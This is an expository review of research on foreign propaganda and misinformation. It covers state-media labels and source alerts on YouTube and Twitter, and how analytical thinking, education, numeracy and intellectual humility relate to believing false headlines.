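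Peisakhin and Rozenas found much the same pattern in Ukraine, where Russian television persuaded sympathetic viewers and repelled hostile ones. Kao thinks voters were unusually open to persuasion during Han's campaign, because his unconventional candidacy left many of his party's natural supporters unsure and about 40 per cent of the electorate had no party affiliation.

The sponsorship was only partly hidden, since the *China Times* has a reputation as the most pro-Beijing of Taiwan's major media. A reader who knew this could have discounted what she read. Kao cites some earlier evidence that audiences correct for a bias they know about, and other evidence that they often correct too little. His experiment can't show which happened here, because he didn't tell a random half of the readers about the owner's ties to China. Experiments with labels make a similar comparison between informed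 and uninformed readers.

### Labels that people don't see

People may not know who sponsors an outlet even when the sponsor isn't hidden. In a YouGov survey for NewsGuard, only about one in five Americans knew who controls RT, which dropped the name Russia Today in 2009. In 2018 YouTube began to put a notice under videos from state-funded channels. It applied the policy inconsistently at first, and about a year later ProPublica found 57 such channels without the notice.

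Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested YouTube's state media label on 580 Americans in April 2020 and on 1,275 in July, using a different video. Some people watched a clip about birdwatching and others watched an RT video about American elections. The RT video had either no label, YouTube's label below the picture, or the same words across the screen for ten seconds at the start and end.

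In April, YouTube's label was a light grey box, and people who saw it were no more likely to know that Russia funds RT than people who did not. By July YouTube had made the box blue, and the share of people who saw it and knew rose from 36 to 51 per cent. Among those who saw the words on the screen itself, 64 per cent knew.

The RT video from July accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a label, it lowered trust in outlets like CNN and NBC by 5 per cent compared with the birdwatching clip. YouTube's label reduced this loss, and the on-screen label seemed to remove it.

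That is more than the on-screen label could have achieved just by informing people. Without a label, about 59 per cent of viewers didn't know who funded RT, and the on-screen label cut that to 36 per cent. Even if knowing about the funding protected people completely, the loss of trust should have shrunk only from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent (5 × 36 ÷ 59). The label may also have reminded people of something they already knew but weren't thinking about, or chance may have exaggerated its effect.

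Later researchers tested the small grey tags that Twitter put under the names of state media accounts. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a May 2022 experiment in which 2,555 Americans rated the accuracy of false tweets from state media on a four-point scale. The average rating was 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A blue fact-check label under the tweet lowered the average to 1.73.

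The most likely reason is that people overlooked the grey tags. Only 15 to 31 per cent of those shown one could recall it correctly, depending on the wording, while 11 per cent of those shown no label thought they remembered a state media tag. Most people did pay attention to the tweets, since 84 per cent could pick out one they had seen.

| Notice | Share who noticed or recalled it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
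| YouTube's grey box under the video, April 2020 | 38 per cent | No gain in knowledge |
| YouTube's blue box under the video, July 2020 | 51 per cent | Part of the lost trust returned |
| Same words on the screen | 71 to 75 per cent | No clear loss of trust in July |
| Twitter's grey tag under the account name, 2022 | 15 to 31 per cent | None |
| Blue fact-check label under the tweet, 2022 | 52 per cent | False tweets seemed less accurate |

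Software designers know that people often ignore security warnings. In a laboratory study for *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021), participants also routinely ignored disinformation warnings placed beside search results or articles. They did notice warnings that interrupted them before a page opened, and they looked for the information elsewhere. But frequent interruptions annoy people, which gives platforms a commercial reason to prefer small grey text.

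Evidence from Twitter suggests that labels may have mattered more than that experiment implies. An observational study found that people apparently shared less Chinese state media after Twitter introduced the labels, and engagement with state media seems to have increased after Twitter dropped them in April 2023. However, a platform that changes its labels may also change how often it recommends the same accounts, so readers' reactions to the labels may not explain these changes.

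### Unmasking a speaker who was hiding

RT and CGTN don't deny who owns them. *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck, 2021) tested something closer to covert sponsorship, using posts that appeared to come from ordinary people. In October 2020, 1,483 Americans saw a post based on real disinformation about the coming election. Democrats saw one about Republicans suppressing votes, and Republicans saw one about Democrats committing fraud, so each party received a message it was likely to welcome. Some people also saw a prominent alert that identified the account as the Russian government's, or as a foreign government's.

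On Twitter, the alerts made Democrats 23 to 26 per cent less likely to call the post true, and Republicans 8 to 17 per cent less likely. On Facebook, the Russian alert made Democrats about 19 per cent less likely to believe the post, but neither alert had a clear effect on Republicans.

As Sperber and colleagues would expect, most groups trusted the message less once they knew who was behind it, even though it flattered their party. The Republicans on Facebook mostly still accepted it, as Williams's theory suggests, but this is weak evidence. The sample was split into 12 groups averaging about 124 people, and each person saw the platform they preferred, so the Facebook and Twitter groups may have differed in other ways.

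The alerts carried a prominent warning symbol, which some people may have taken, like a fact-check, to mean that the post was false. The researchers used only disinformation, so they couldn't tell whether an alert would also have put people off a true post.

### What people make of a label

A notice about funding may make people more suspicious of everything without making them better at judging what to trust. In Nassetta and Gross's experiment, people who saw YouTube's label also had less trust in news from social media and from outlets they didn't know. That could be sensible caution, or it could harm small, honest newspapers. *Naming the enemy* (Wagnsson, Östervall and Angwald, 2025) examines the danger that warnings about foreign disinformation will make people too wary of reliable media. Twitter's grey tags did not reduce belief in true tweets, but hardly anyone noticed them, so that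 result offers little reassurance.

People also disagree about what state funding implies. In the Twitter experiment, a third of participants reported at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media, and the tags seem to have made false tweets more believable to people who trusted such media. A 2023 experiment by Tao and Horiuchi found that tags made no difference for authoritarian countries' outlets but made posts from democracies' state outlets seem more accurate. According to *Look who's watching* (2021), Voice of America and Al Jazeera English have objected that YouTube's notices put independent journalism in the same class as RT. A label that distinguished who pays for an outlet from who controls its reporting would be more informative, but somebody would have to decide which outlets are independent.

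Labels also get lost when content is reposted. Nassetta and Gross describe how material from RT passes through other websites until it looks like an ordinary article in an American outlet, without the notice YouTube puts on RT's page.

### When the speaker means what he says

Disclosure is hardest to interpret when the speaker is sincere. In the Washington Examiner's *How the CCP’s propaganda machine uses Western elites to bolster its legitimacy*, the economist Ken Kuttner of Williams College says he didn't know about CGTN's official status when he went on the channel to discuss American inflation. He saw no obvious political agenda in the segment, but learning of the network's links to the Communist Party's propaganda department made him "hesitant to appear again". The information was useful to him, since he could then decide whether to lend the channel his reputation. It is less clear what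 his viewers should have done with it, since his account of inflation was no worse for being given on CGTN.

A sponsor who picks sincere speakers mainly distorts how common their opinions seem. Suppose 100 commentators have equal audiences, and 30 oppose aid to Ukraine while 70 support it. A foreign state secretly pays ten opponents, who use the money to reach five times as many people. The opponents' total audience is now 20 + (10 × 5), or 70, the same as the supporters'. A viewer who judges by what she comes across will think commentators are evenly divided, though none of them has changed his mind or told a lie.

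If this viewer learns who paid the ten commentators, she should believe that opposition is less common than it looks and ask why the sponsor chose them. She has little reason to think less of an argument she can check for herself. But a label on one video will probably make her doubt the argument without correcting her impression of how many people agree with it. To correct that impression, she would need to know that the sponsor paid all ten.

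Platforms also can't label a payment they don't know about. They can list state broadcasters, but they had no reason to put a notice on Tenet's videos before the indictment. Guessing would be unfair, because if TikTok labelled the 204 pro-China influencers as Chinese agents, it would probably be accusing many people who simply like China or want the advertising money.

None of these experiments told an audience that a sincere commentator had been taking a foreign state's money without knowing it. Researchers could test this with the existing TikTok videos. One group would see a video without comment, another would learn that the Chinese government had paid its creator to make it, and a third would learn that the government had only promoted a creator who already held these views. If viewers reacted the same way to both disclosures, they would be treating a sincere speaker whom the government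 chose to promote as if the government had dictated the message.

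## Tests of intelligence, education and knowledge

Graduates in the TikTok experiment weren't immune to pro-China videos, but the experiment was too small to show whether education gave them moderate protection. Pooling many experiments can give more precise answers, though nearly all the experiments suitable for pooling use short news headlines. People who score high on analytical thinking fall for false headlines less often than others. Education makes much less difference. People who are good with numbers read data more accurately than others, but seem just as partisan. The largest studies didn't measure political knowledge.

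### Thirty-one headline experiments

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, collected the original answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. Because they had individual answers instead of published averages, they could analyse all the experiments in the same way and separate discernment from response bias, which many of the original researchers hadn't done.

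Participants judged 68 per cent of the headlines correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did about equally well on true and false headlines, so on average they were not biased towards either answer. The table shows how discernment and response bias changed with each trait when the other traits in the analysis were held at their average. Sultan and colleagues give response bias the opposite sign from *c*, so a positive number in the last column means people were more inclined to call headlines true.

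| | Discernment | Readiness to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (may be chance) | +0.10 |
| Greater age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Headline suits the reader's party | +0.10 (may be chance) | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | +0.16 (may be chance) | +1.03 |

The effect sizes depend partly on how the researchers scaled each trait, so small differences between rows mean little. But the rows for analytical thinking and education differ a lot. Analytical thinkers were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and somewhat less trusting of headlines overall. Better-educated people were not clearly better at telling them apart, and were slightly more trusting.

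Together, the two columns give the tendency to accept a false headline, b − d′/2, where b is the readiness to say "true". More analytical thinking lowers this tendency substantially (−0.19 − 0.33 = −0.52), while more education raises it very slightly (0.10 − 0.035, or about 0.07). For true headlines the tendency is b + d′/2, which more education raises by about 0.14. More educated people therefore accepted a few more headlines of both kinds, which is sensible when most news is true but doesn't help against propaganda.

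Familiarity with a headline had the strongest link with calling it true, in line with the repetition experiments. Only six of the 31 experiments measured familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports. People who believe a headline may be more likely to think they have seen it before, so the effect of familiarity is probably smaller than this link suggests.

Analytical thinkers also do better outside the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested 34,286 people in 16 countries on claims about COVID-19, and in every country the more analytical participants were better at telling true claims from false ones. This is a correlation, so something else about analytical people could explain the result. Sultan and colleagues note that researchers don't know exactly what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures. High scorers may put in more effort, resist a general urge to believe, or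 remember which sources are reliable.

### Why studies of education disagree

Another large study seems to contradict the finding on education. In 2025 Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo and colleagues published results from 66,242 people in 24 countries. The fullest account is Dolan (2025), *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. Between June 2023 and July 2024, volunteers judged 20 headlines on a website. Ten were real, from politically neutral outlets, and ten were fakes that the test's designers had made with AI. People who had left education after high school or earlier were more vulnerable to misinformation, consistently scoring lower than those with more formal education.

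Both results can be right, because the two teams asked slightly different questions. Sultan and colleagues estimated what education adds among equally analytical people. Dolan lists gender, generation, education and politics among the traits that Kyrychenko and colleagues compared, but not analytical thinking, so their figure for education includes any advantage graduates have from being more analytical on average.

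Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that analytical people get 15 of the 20 headlines right and others get 12, whatever their education. Suppose also that 60 per cent of graduates are analytical, but only 40 per cent of non-graduates:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical people's score | 15 | 15 |
| Other people's score | 12 | 12 |
| Average score | 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 12 = 13.8 | 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 12 = 13.2 |

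On average, graduates would do better than non-graduates, but they would do no better than non-graduates who are equally analytical. The calculation doesn't show whether universities make people analytical or admit people who already are. If they make people analytical, Sultan and colleagues' figure understates the effect of education.

Study size also matters. In the pooled analysis, the plausible range for education's effect on discernment is 0.00 to 0.13, so the data are quite compatible with a small benefit. Kyrychenko and colleagues had nearly six times as many people, so they could detect smaller differences.

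Their participants were also unusual in having chosen to take a test of their ability to spot fake news. The test was available only in English, so in countries where English is a second language, better-educated people probably understood it better. That could raise their scores without making them any harder to deceive in their own language. How participants are recruited can make a large difference. In the pooled analysis, discernment was 0.6 higher among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, than among those from Lucid, another recruitment platform. That difference is about as large as the figure for analytical thinking.

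The test comes from Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. A University of British Columbia press release, *Who is most likely to fall for fake news?*, describes it as rigorously validated by psychologists, though several of those psychologists also ran the 24-country study. A standard test makes groups easier to compare, but it can't show that the education gap would be as large for the false claims a foreign ministry would choose.

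Other studies have found that education has almost no effect. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, a 2020 study of 4,733 people in five countries, found that better-educated people were very slightly more susceptible. Education made a difference of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for age on the same scale, and its effect was not clearly different from zero in any single country. A degree is therefore weak evidence that someone can spot a false claim. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which takes a few minutes, is a much better guide.

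Knowledge is harder to assess because researchers rarely measure it alongside judgements of headlines. Sultan and colleagues suggest that accumulated knowledge could explain older people's good results. Other explanations are possible, since older people follow the news more closely in some countries, and those who take part in online studies are probably more at ease with computers than others of their age.

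*Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (Kwek, Peh and colleagues, 2023), a review of 87 articles, cites a study in which people who claimed more knowledge than they had were more likely to believe disinformation. That finding concerns exaggerated claims of knowledge, not knowledge itself. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to give people a factual quiz and compare those with different scores but the same education and analytical thinking.

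### Numerate partisans and a table about guns

Headlines are short and need no calculation, but Kahan thought that intelligence would do harm when evidence was difficult enough for skill to affect how people interpreted it. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and a small table of invented results. Some people read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't.

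Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers for one version. Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75 per cent |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84 per cent |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so the right answer is that these cities were more likely to see crime fall. Most people use a shortcut instead. They may compare 223 with 75 and notice that crime rose in most cities with a ban, which ignores the cities without one. Or they may compare 223 with 107, which ignores that the study included more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one. Either way, they conclude that the ban increased crime. Other participants saw the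 same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the right answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, and the shortcuts suggested the opposite.

Overall, 59 per cent of people got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance, because the shortcuts led to the wrong answer. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on the skin cream problem. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 per cent were right about the skin cream but only 57 per cent were right about the gun ban.

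Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much numeracy helped by comparing people who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. When the right answer suited their politics, the more numerate were more likely to get it right, by 21 percentage points among conservative Republicans and 32 among liberal Democrats. When the right answer was unwelcome, the gaps were only 3 and 11 points, which could be due to chance. As a result, the more numerate did 45 points better when the answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome, compared with 25 points for the less numerate.

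Kahan's explanation is that numerate people stop at the shortcut if they like its answer, and do the arithmetic and find the mistake only if they don't. Less numerate people can't find the mistake even if they want to.

One unexpected result fits this less neatly. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban went with more crime. Kahan and colleagues thought that many people of all parties may have expected such a ban to fail. If so, people's earlier beliefs influenced how they read the table even when their party identity didn't. Numerate people might then be relying more on those beliefs rather than defending their group.

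### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged Kahan's theory with a study of headlines. People who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false headlines suited their own party. Pennycook and Rand took this as support for their own theory. Kwek and colleagues only partly agree, concluding that analytical thinking protects people when they use it to find out what is true, but that it is too early to dismiss motivated reasoning.

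Researchers have also repeated the experiment with the table. One of the best-known replications is Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which has three of the same authors, describes the replication as failing to find Kahan's pattern.

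Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class that outcome as mixed. They list one Australian study that reproduced Kahan's result, six that did not and three with mixed results. This count depends partly on judgement. They list Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' (2019) *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* as a failure, but Connor, Sullivan and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the effect and had failed only to find greater polarisation among the highly numerate.

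Kahan had objected that some earlier failures to replicate his result used samples that were small and untypical of Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore asked one of the original researchers whether their planned panel was representative enough, and the researcher agreed that it was. They tested 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as Kahan, each on one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The numbers in the table were the same as Kahan's.

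People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. Each step up the numeracy scale raised their chance of being right by about the same amount whether the answer suited their politics (11.1 points) or not (11.0 points).

On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. A welcome answer made a difference of 19 points to the less numerate half and only 2 points to the more numerate half. Only about 470 people saw that subject, so this result is no firmer than Kahan's. The results on taxes came closest to Kahan's pattern, though that could be chance. The average over all five subjects is the strongest evidence, and it contradicts Kahan's prediction that the gap between the parties would grow with numeracy.

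Numerate partisans were more accurate than others, but their partisan bias was neither larger nor smaller. Stagnaro and colleagues checked whether earlier beliefs could explain the bias. People were 6 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer fitted what they had believed about the policy, but the effect of political identity remained at about 8 points. Reasonable doubts about surprising data therefore seem to explain only part of the bias, though the study measured earlier beliefs with just one question.

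Later results are less consistent. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk and found no sign of Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by party and ideology, but it did appear when they grouped them by their earlier opinion on whether gun control reduces crime. They registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 participants, so registration gave less protection than usual against wishful analysis. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that numerate people were better at comparing two invented studies, but its evidence on whether numeracy strengthens bias towards one's own opinion was inconclusive.

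Yu and Opfer also showed each group of cities as a line, with one part shaded for rising crime and the other for falling crime. The lines were the same length, so people could see the proportions without dividing. Accuracy was 75 per cent higher than with the table, whether or not people liked the answer. About half of all answers were right, which implies accuracy of roughly 36 per cent with the table and 64 per cent with the lines. The difference is three times the effect of political identity in Stagnaro and colleagues' study. Much of what looks like stubbornness may therefore be trouble with fractions, and a propagandist could mislead many people by choosing a confusing format.

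### Analytical thinkers and their own side

The pooled headline data show a weaker version of Kahan's pattern. People of all kinds were more willing to accept a headline that suited their party, and Sultan and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger in analytical thinkers. Their readiness to say "true" rose by a further 0.16 for each step towards a headline that favoured their party. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and larger single studies have failed to find it. Hubeny and colleagues also found no robust link between analytical thinking and myside bias.

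Even if the effect is real, it doesn't mean that analytical thinkers believe more of their own side's falsehoods. Analytical thinking lowers the tendency to accept an average false headline by 0.52, and the extra partisan leaning offsets only 0.16 of that for a headline one step more congenial than average. For example, an analytical partisan might accept 29 per cent of the false headlines that flatter her party and 11 per cent of those that flatter the other, while a less analytical partisan might accept 44 and 33 per cent. The analytical partisan accepts fewer falsehoods of both kinds, but her gap between the two sides is wider, at 18 points against 11.

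This partly reconciles Kahan with Pennycook and Rand. Their theories differ most clearly on how analytical people judge false headlines that suit their party, and there Pennycook and Rand's prediction was right. Kahan may still be right that clever partisans disagree with each other more than less clever ones do. Two analytical people from opposite parties could both be well informed and still find each other very biased.

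Pennycook and Rand argue that people believe falsehoods because they don't stop to think. If so, distracting people should make them believe more falsehoods. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, tested this on 634 people at Chilean universities, almost all of them students. Participants judged 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them while trying to remember a five-digit number. The extra task slowed them down and they often forgot the number, but they accepted no more false headlines than they did without it, which weakens Pennycook and Rand's explanation.

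People who scored higher on cognitive reflection still discerned better. So analytical people's advantage may come more from lasting qualities, such as what they know or how they usually deal with claims, than from the effort they make at the moment. Or remembering five digits may have been too easy, or people may have made up for the distraction by taking longer. The result also doesn't support Mercier's prediction that tired and distracted people will accept less.

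Puebla and colleagues also measured what they call naïve scepticism, a habit of rejecting claims, especially official ones, without examining the evidence. People with more of it were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This fits the distinction between humility and cynicism, since people who pride themselves on doubting everything seem easier to fool than people who check claims.

### Clever people's opinion of themselves

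People who are good at spotting falsehoods may not be good at knowing when they have missed one. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied a related question, whether people recognize their own biases. They described well-known mental biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Most thought that others were more biased than they were, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. People with greater cognitive ability had this blind spot just as much, and if anything slightly more. People without it were no better at avoiding the biases.

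Clever people do better than average on many reasoning problems, so it is understandable that they expect to be less susceptible to propaganda than their neighbours. But their advantage does not extend to every kind of error. Intelligence gives no clear protection against the effect of repetition, for example, so a clever person who expects to be less susceptible to it is probably wrong.

In a 2021 study of overconfidence about news, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues asked Americans to judge headlines and then rate their ability to recognise made-up news compared with other people's. According to Dobbs and colleagues, three in four overrated themselves, and the correlation between people's self-ratings and their actual skill was only 0.08 to 0.10, which means that self-ratings accounted for at most about one per cent of the differences in skill. Those who overrated themselves also visited unreliable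 websites more often and were more willing to share false stories. Overconfidence may make people careless, or people who like such websites may think the websites have taught them to see through the news.

Lyons and colleagues also found that the worst performers overrated themselves most, but this is partly arithmetic. If everybody thought they were better than 70 per cent of the population, 70 per cent of people would overrate themselves, and those at the bottom would do so most, even though nobody's self-rating depended on their ability. The low correlation is more informative, because it shows that people hardly know where they stand.

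People judge their individual answers better than they judge how they compare with other Americans. Confidence ratings collected by Dobbs and colleagues showed that all the groups they compared, including Democrats, Republicans, young and old, had good insight into which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Fischer and colleagues had found much the same with claims about COVID-19, where the average insight score was 0.86 and the ideal was 1. A person can tell whether she is sure of an answer by examining her own reasons, but to tell whether she does better than other Americans, she has to know how well they do.

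Education doesn't seem to make people much better at judging their own ability. In the 24-country study, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but Dolan reports that those with a bachelor's or graduate degree judged themselves slightly less accurately than people with a high-school education or less. A graduate who trusts her general ability to spot propaganda is therefore relying on poor evidence. She would do better to ask how sure she is of a particular claim, and why.

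### What headlines can't test

All the headline studies used false headlines that someone had already identified. Sultan and colleagues note that researchers mostly take these from fact-checking organisations and take true headlines from mainstream news. The studies therefore leave out lies that no fact-checker has caught, which may be the most convincing.

Tests that ask people to judge headlines also miss propaganda made of true statements, because they score those statements as true. Suppose a foreign state wants Americans to think their cities are collapsing, and promotes ten accurate reports of violent crime from the thousands of local stories published that week. A careful reader who calls all ten true gets full marks for discernment. She may still finish with a badly exaggerated idea of how much crime there is, which the test doesn't measure. Analytical thinking might help her notice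 that ten stories can't show a trend, but we can't learn from a headline test whether it does.

The tests also never require people to work out who paid for a message. Some of the pooled experiments displayed the news outlet's name beside each headline, and people in those experiments discerned better, by 0.44. The experiments differed in other ways, so the names may not be the whole reason, but it makes sense that people use them. The names help only if they are reliable guides, and real outlets published work by journalists the Iranian operation had invented.

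Kahan's table is closer to this sort of deception than any headline is, because every number in it is correct and a hasty reader still reaches the wrong conclusion. But a real propagandist could print only part of the table. A campaign against gun control could announce that crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban and leave out the cities without one. Even numerate readers would then lack the figures they need, and the useful skill would be noticing that a comparison is missing.

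Researchers could test this by showing people only the top row and letting them ask for more information before answering. If numerate people asked for the figures from cities without a ban more often than others did, whichever party the top row favoured, numeracy would protect them against selective evidence. If they asked only when the top row displeased them, Kahan would be right about selective evidence, the kind that matters most for propaganda.

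Finally, everyone in these experiments sees the same number of false claims, but outside them some people see more than others. Suppose graduates believe 30 per cent of the false claims they see and other people believe 40 per cent. If graduates see 20 a month because they follow politics more closely, and others see 10, graduates will acquire six false beliefs a month and others four. Ellul's argument about intellectuals was partly about exposure, and people who were very interested in politics did interact more with the Russian accounts on Twitter. So sophisticated people could be harder to fool with any one claim, as headline tests suggest, and still be fooled by propaganda more often.

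## Surveys and experiments on intellectual humility

Clever people are better than most at spotting false headlines, but they are no more aware of their own biases. Humility might help with that, because someone who accepts that she may be wrong has a reason to check what she reads and to change her mind if it turns out to be false. Psychologists began publishing research on humility and misinformation only around 2020. Most of these studies use questionnaires, and a few are experiments that try to make people humbler.

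### Asking people how humble they are

In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017) collected definitions of intellectual humility for a new questionnaire and found that scholars disagree about what it is. Some mean only that a person recognises the limits of her knowledge. Others include how she treats people who disagree with her and whether she takes a challenge to her opinions as an insult.

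The questionnaires differ in the same way. Hubeny and colleagues used a short one with six statements, such as "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be ...". People rated each statement from 1 ("Not like me at all") to 5 ("Very much like me"). The longer Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale measures whether people avoid overconfidence, keep their ego out of their opinions, are open to revising those opinions, and respect other people's.

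People's ratings of their own humility may not measure it well. Arrogant people may say that they question their opinions all the time, while humble people may remember the times they didn't. In both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies, the average score was about 3.9 out of 5, so most people thought they were fairly humble. People's ratings of their own skill at recognising fake news are almost unrelated to their actual skill, and their ratings of humility could be just as inaccurate.

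People's ratings of their own humility do seem to measure something, though. Alfano and colleagues also questioned 107 people who knew the participants well. According to Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, their answers matched the participants' own reasonably well, but least well for open-mindedness. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes a study by the psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues in which people who scored high on humility were more sensitive to the strength of an argument. Scores on another humility scale stayed much the same over five months, but this is weaker evidence because a vain person may overrate himself every time.

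Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking partly avoid the problem. Hubeny and colleagues, for example, used the statement "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions". This is about how people in general should think, so respondents can agree with it without boasting. People can also be intellectually humble without being actively open-minded. Someone might readily admit that she could be wrong about Ukraine but never look for evidence that she is.

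### Humble people believe somewhat fewer falsehoods

*Clarifying the Relations between Intellectual Humility and Misinformation* (Bowes and Tasimi, 2022) compared intellectual humility with belief in pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and fake news in three groups of people. Humbler people generally believed all three less, but the results varied with the questionnaire and the kind of falsehood. *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined results from 27 papers, with 33,814 participants in total.

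| | Average correlation with humility |
|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.11 |
| Belief in fake news | −0.12 |
| Belief in pseudoscience | −0.20 |
| All false beliefs together | −0.15 |
| Intending not to share fake news | 0.06 |
| Intending to investigate misinformation | 0.29 |

A correlation of −0.15 is small. If humility and belief in falsehoods both follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of the humbler half of the population would believe more falsehoods than the typical person, against 55 per cent of the less humble half. Bowes and Fazio expect nine out of ten similar studies to find a correlation between −0.41 and +0.11, so in some settings humble people may believe slightly more falsehoods than less humble people. Most of the participants were American, and the correlation does not establish that humility causes true beliefs, since a good education, for example, could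 encourage both.

On the longer questionnaire, people who didn't consider themselves overconfident believed fewer falsehoods of every kind, with estimates of −0.21 to −0.28. Respecting other people's views, which the questionnaire also measured, seems to offer hardly any protection against being fooled, with estimates of only −0.04 to −0.08.

In *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024) asked 246 people to judge 30 true and 30 false headlines and, after each judgement, to choose whether to report or withhold their answer. People who scored higher on intellectual humility were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They were no more inclined to call headlines false, so their accuracy does not seem to come from a general reluctance to believe things. They were also better at choosing which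 answers to withhold, as one would expect of people who know the limits of their knowledge.

This is probably the best evidence that the questionnaires measure more than how modest people act, because people can't fake knowing which of their answers are wrong, but it comes from a single study of a few hundred people.

### Pride in being rational

Many people who spread false stories say that they care about facts, reason and thinking for themselves. Three surveys between September 2021 and January 2024 tested whether this is true. The 4,800 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, said how strongly they felt a moral duty to base beliefs on logic and evidence, and then how willing they would be to share various news stories. Some were fabricated stories that made one of the parties look stupid or malicious.

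People who moralised rationality more were more willing to share false stories against the other party. Each additional standard deviation on the questionnaire was associated with an increase in willingness of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10 standard deviations in the three surveys. Much of this link seemed to come from a desire for status, since it shrank by 54 to 90 per cent once the researchers allowed for how much people wanted to impress or dominate others.

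In the one survey that also asked about belief, these people believed the false stories against the other party no more than anyone else. They were also slightly more willing to share harmless stories about animal biology, so some of them may just like sharing things. But people who pride themselves on reason are evidently no safer as sources of news, and their pride may help them feel that attacking opponents serves the truth.

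The second and third surveys also measured humility, using the longer questionnaire. The table gives the change in standard deviations for each standard deviation of humility:

| | False stories against the other party | True stories against the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share, 2021 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Willingness to share, 2024 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Belief, 2021 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

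Intellectually humble people were much less inclined to believe false attacks on the other party, but hardly doubted the true ones. They held back from sharing true and false attacks almost equally, so their restraint probably comes more from a dislike of attacking people than from careful checking. It would still hinder a sponsor who wants partisans to pass on his attacks. A campaign that spreads praise, like the TikTok videos about Chengdu and electric cars, wouldn't meet the same resistance.

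Intellectual humility correlated only weakly with analytical thinking (about 0.1). It was more closely linked to not sharing hostile stories than analytical thinking was. Respondents reported only what they would share, and they may behave differently when their friends are watching.

### When humility made no difference

Hubeny and colleagues reached a less favourable result by measuring humility alongside 14 other traits. In their first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, half of them true. Humbler participants accepted fewer of the false ones. The researchers then preregistered the prediction that humbler people would also accept fewer false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and tested it on 222 people, mostly British, of whom 122 favoured the vaccines and 100 opposed them.

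| | False political headlines accepted | False vaccine claims accepted | Discernment, politics | Discernment, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.31 | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Analytical thinking | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

All the figures are correlations, and those for humility, except the −0.17, could be due to chance. The correlations for the other two traits were all too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Humbler people also had only slightly better discernment, even in the first study. If the correlation of −0.36 is right, about 38 per cent of the more open-minded half would accept more false vaccine claims than the typical person, compared with 62 per cent of the less open-minded half.

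Several things could explain why humility was such a weak predictor. With 222 people, the margin of error around −0.01 runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, which includes the −0.12 that Bowes and Fazio found for fake news. A study of this size would detect a link of −0.12 less than half the time. Hubeny and colleagues also used a short questionnaire that leaves out ego and respect, and Bowes and Fazio found that such questionnaires usually show weaker links. The subject may have mattered too, since Bowes and Fazio found no link between humility and belief in fake news about COVID-19, though they had only four results. The study is good evidence that open-minded thinking is the better predictor, but it doesn't show that humility is useless.

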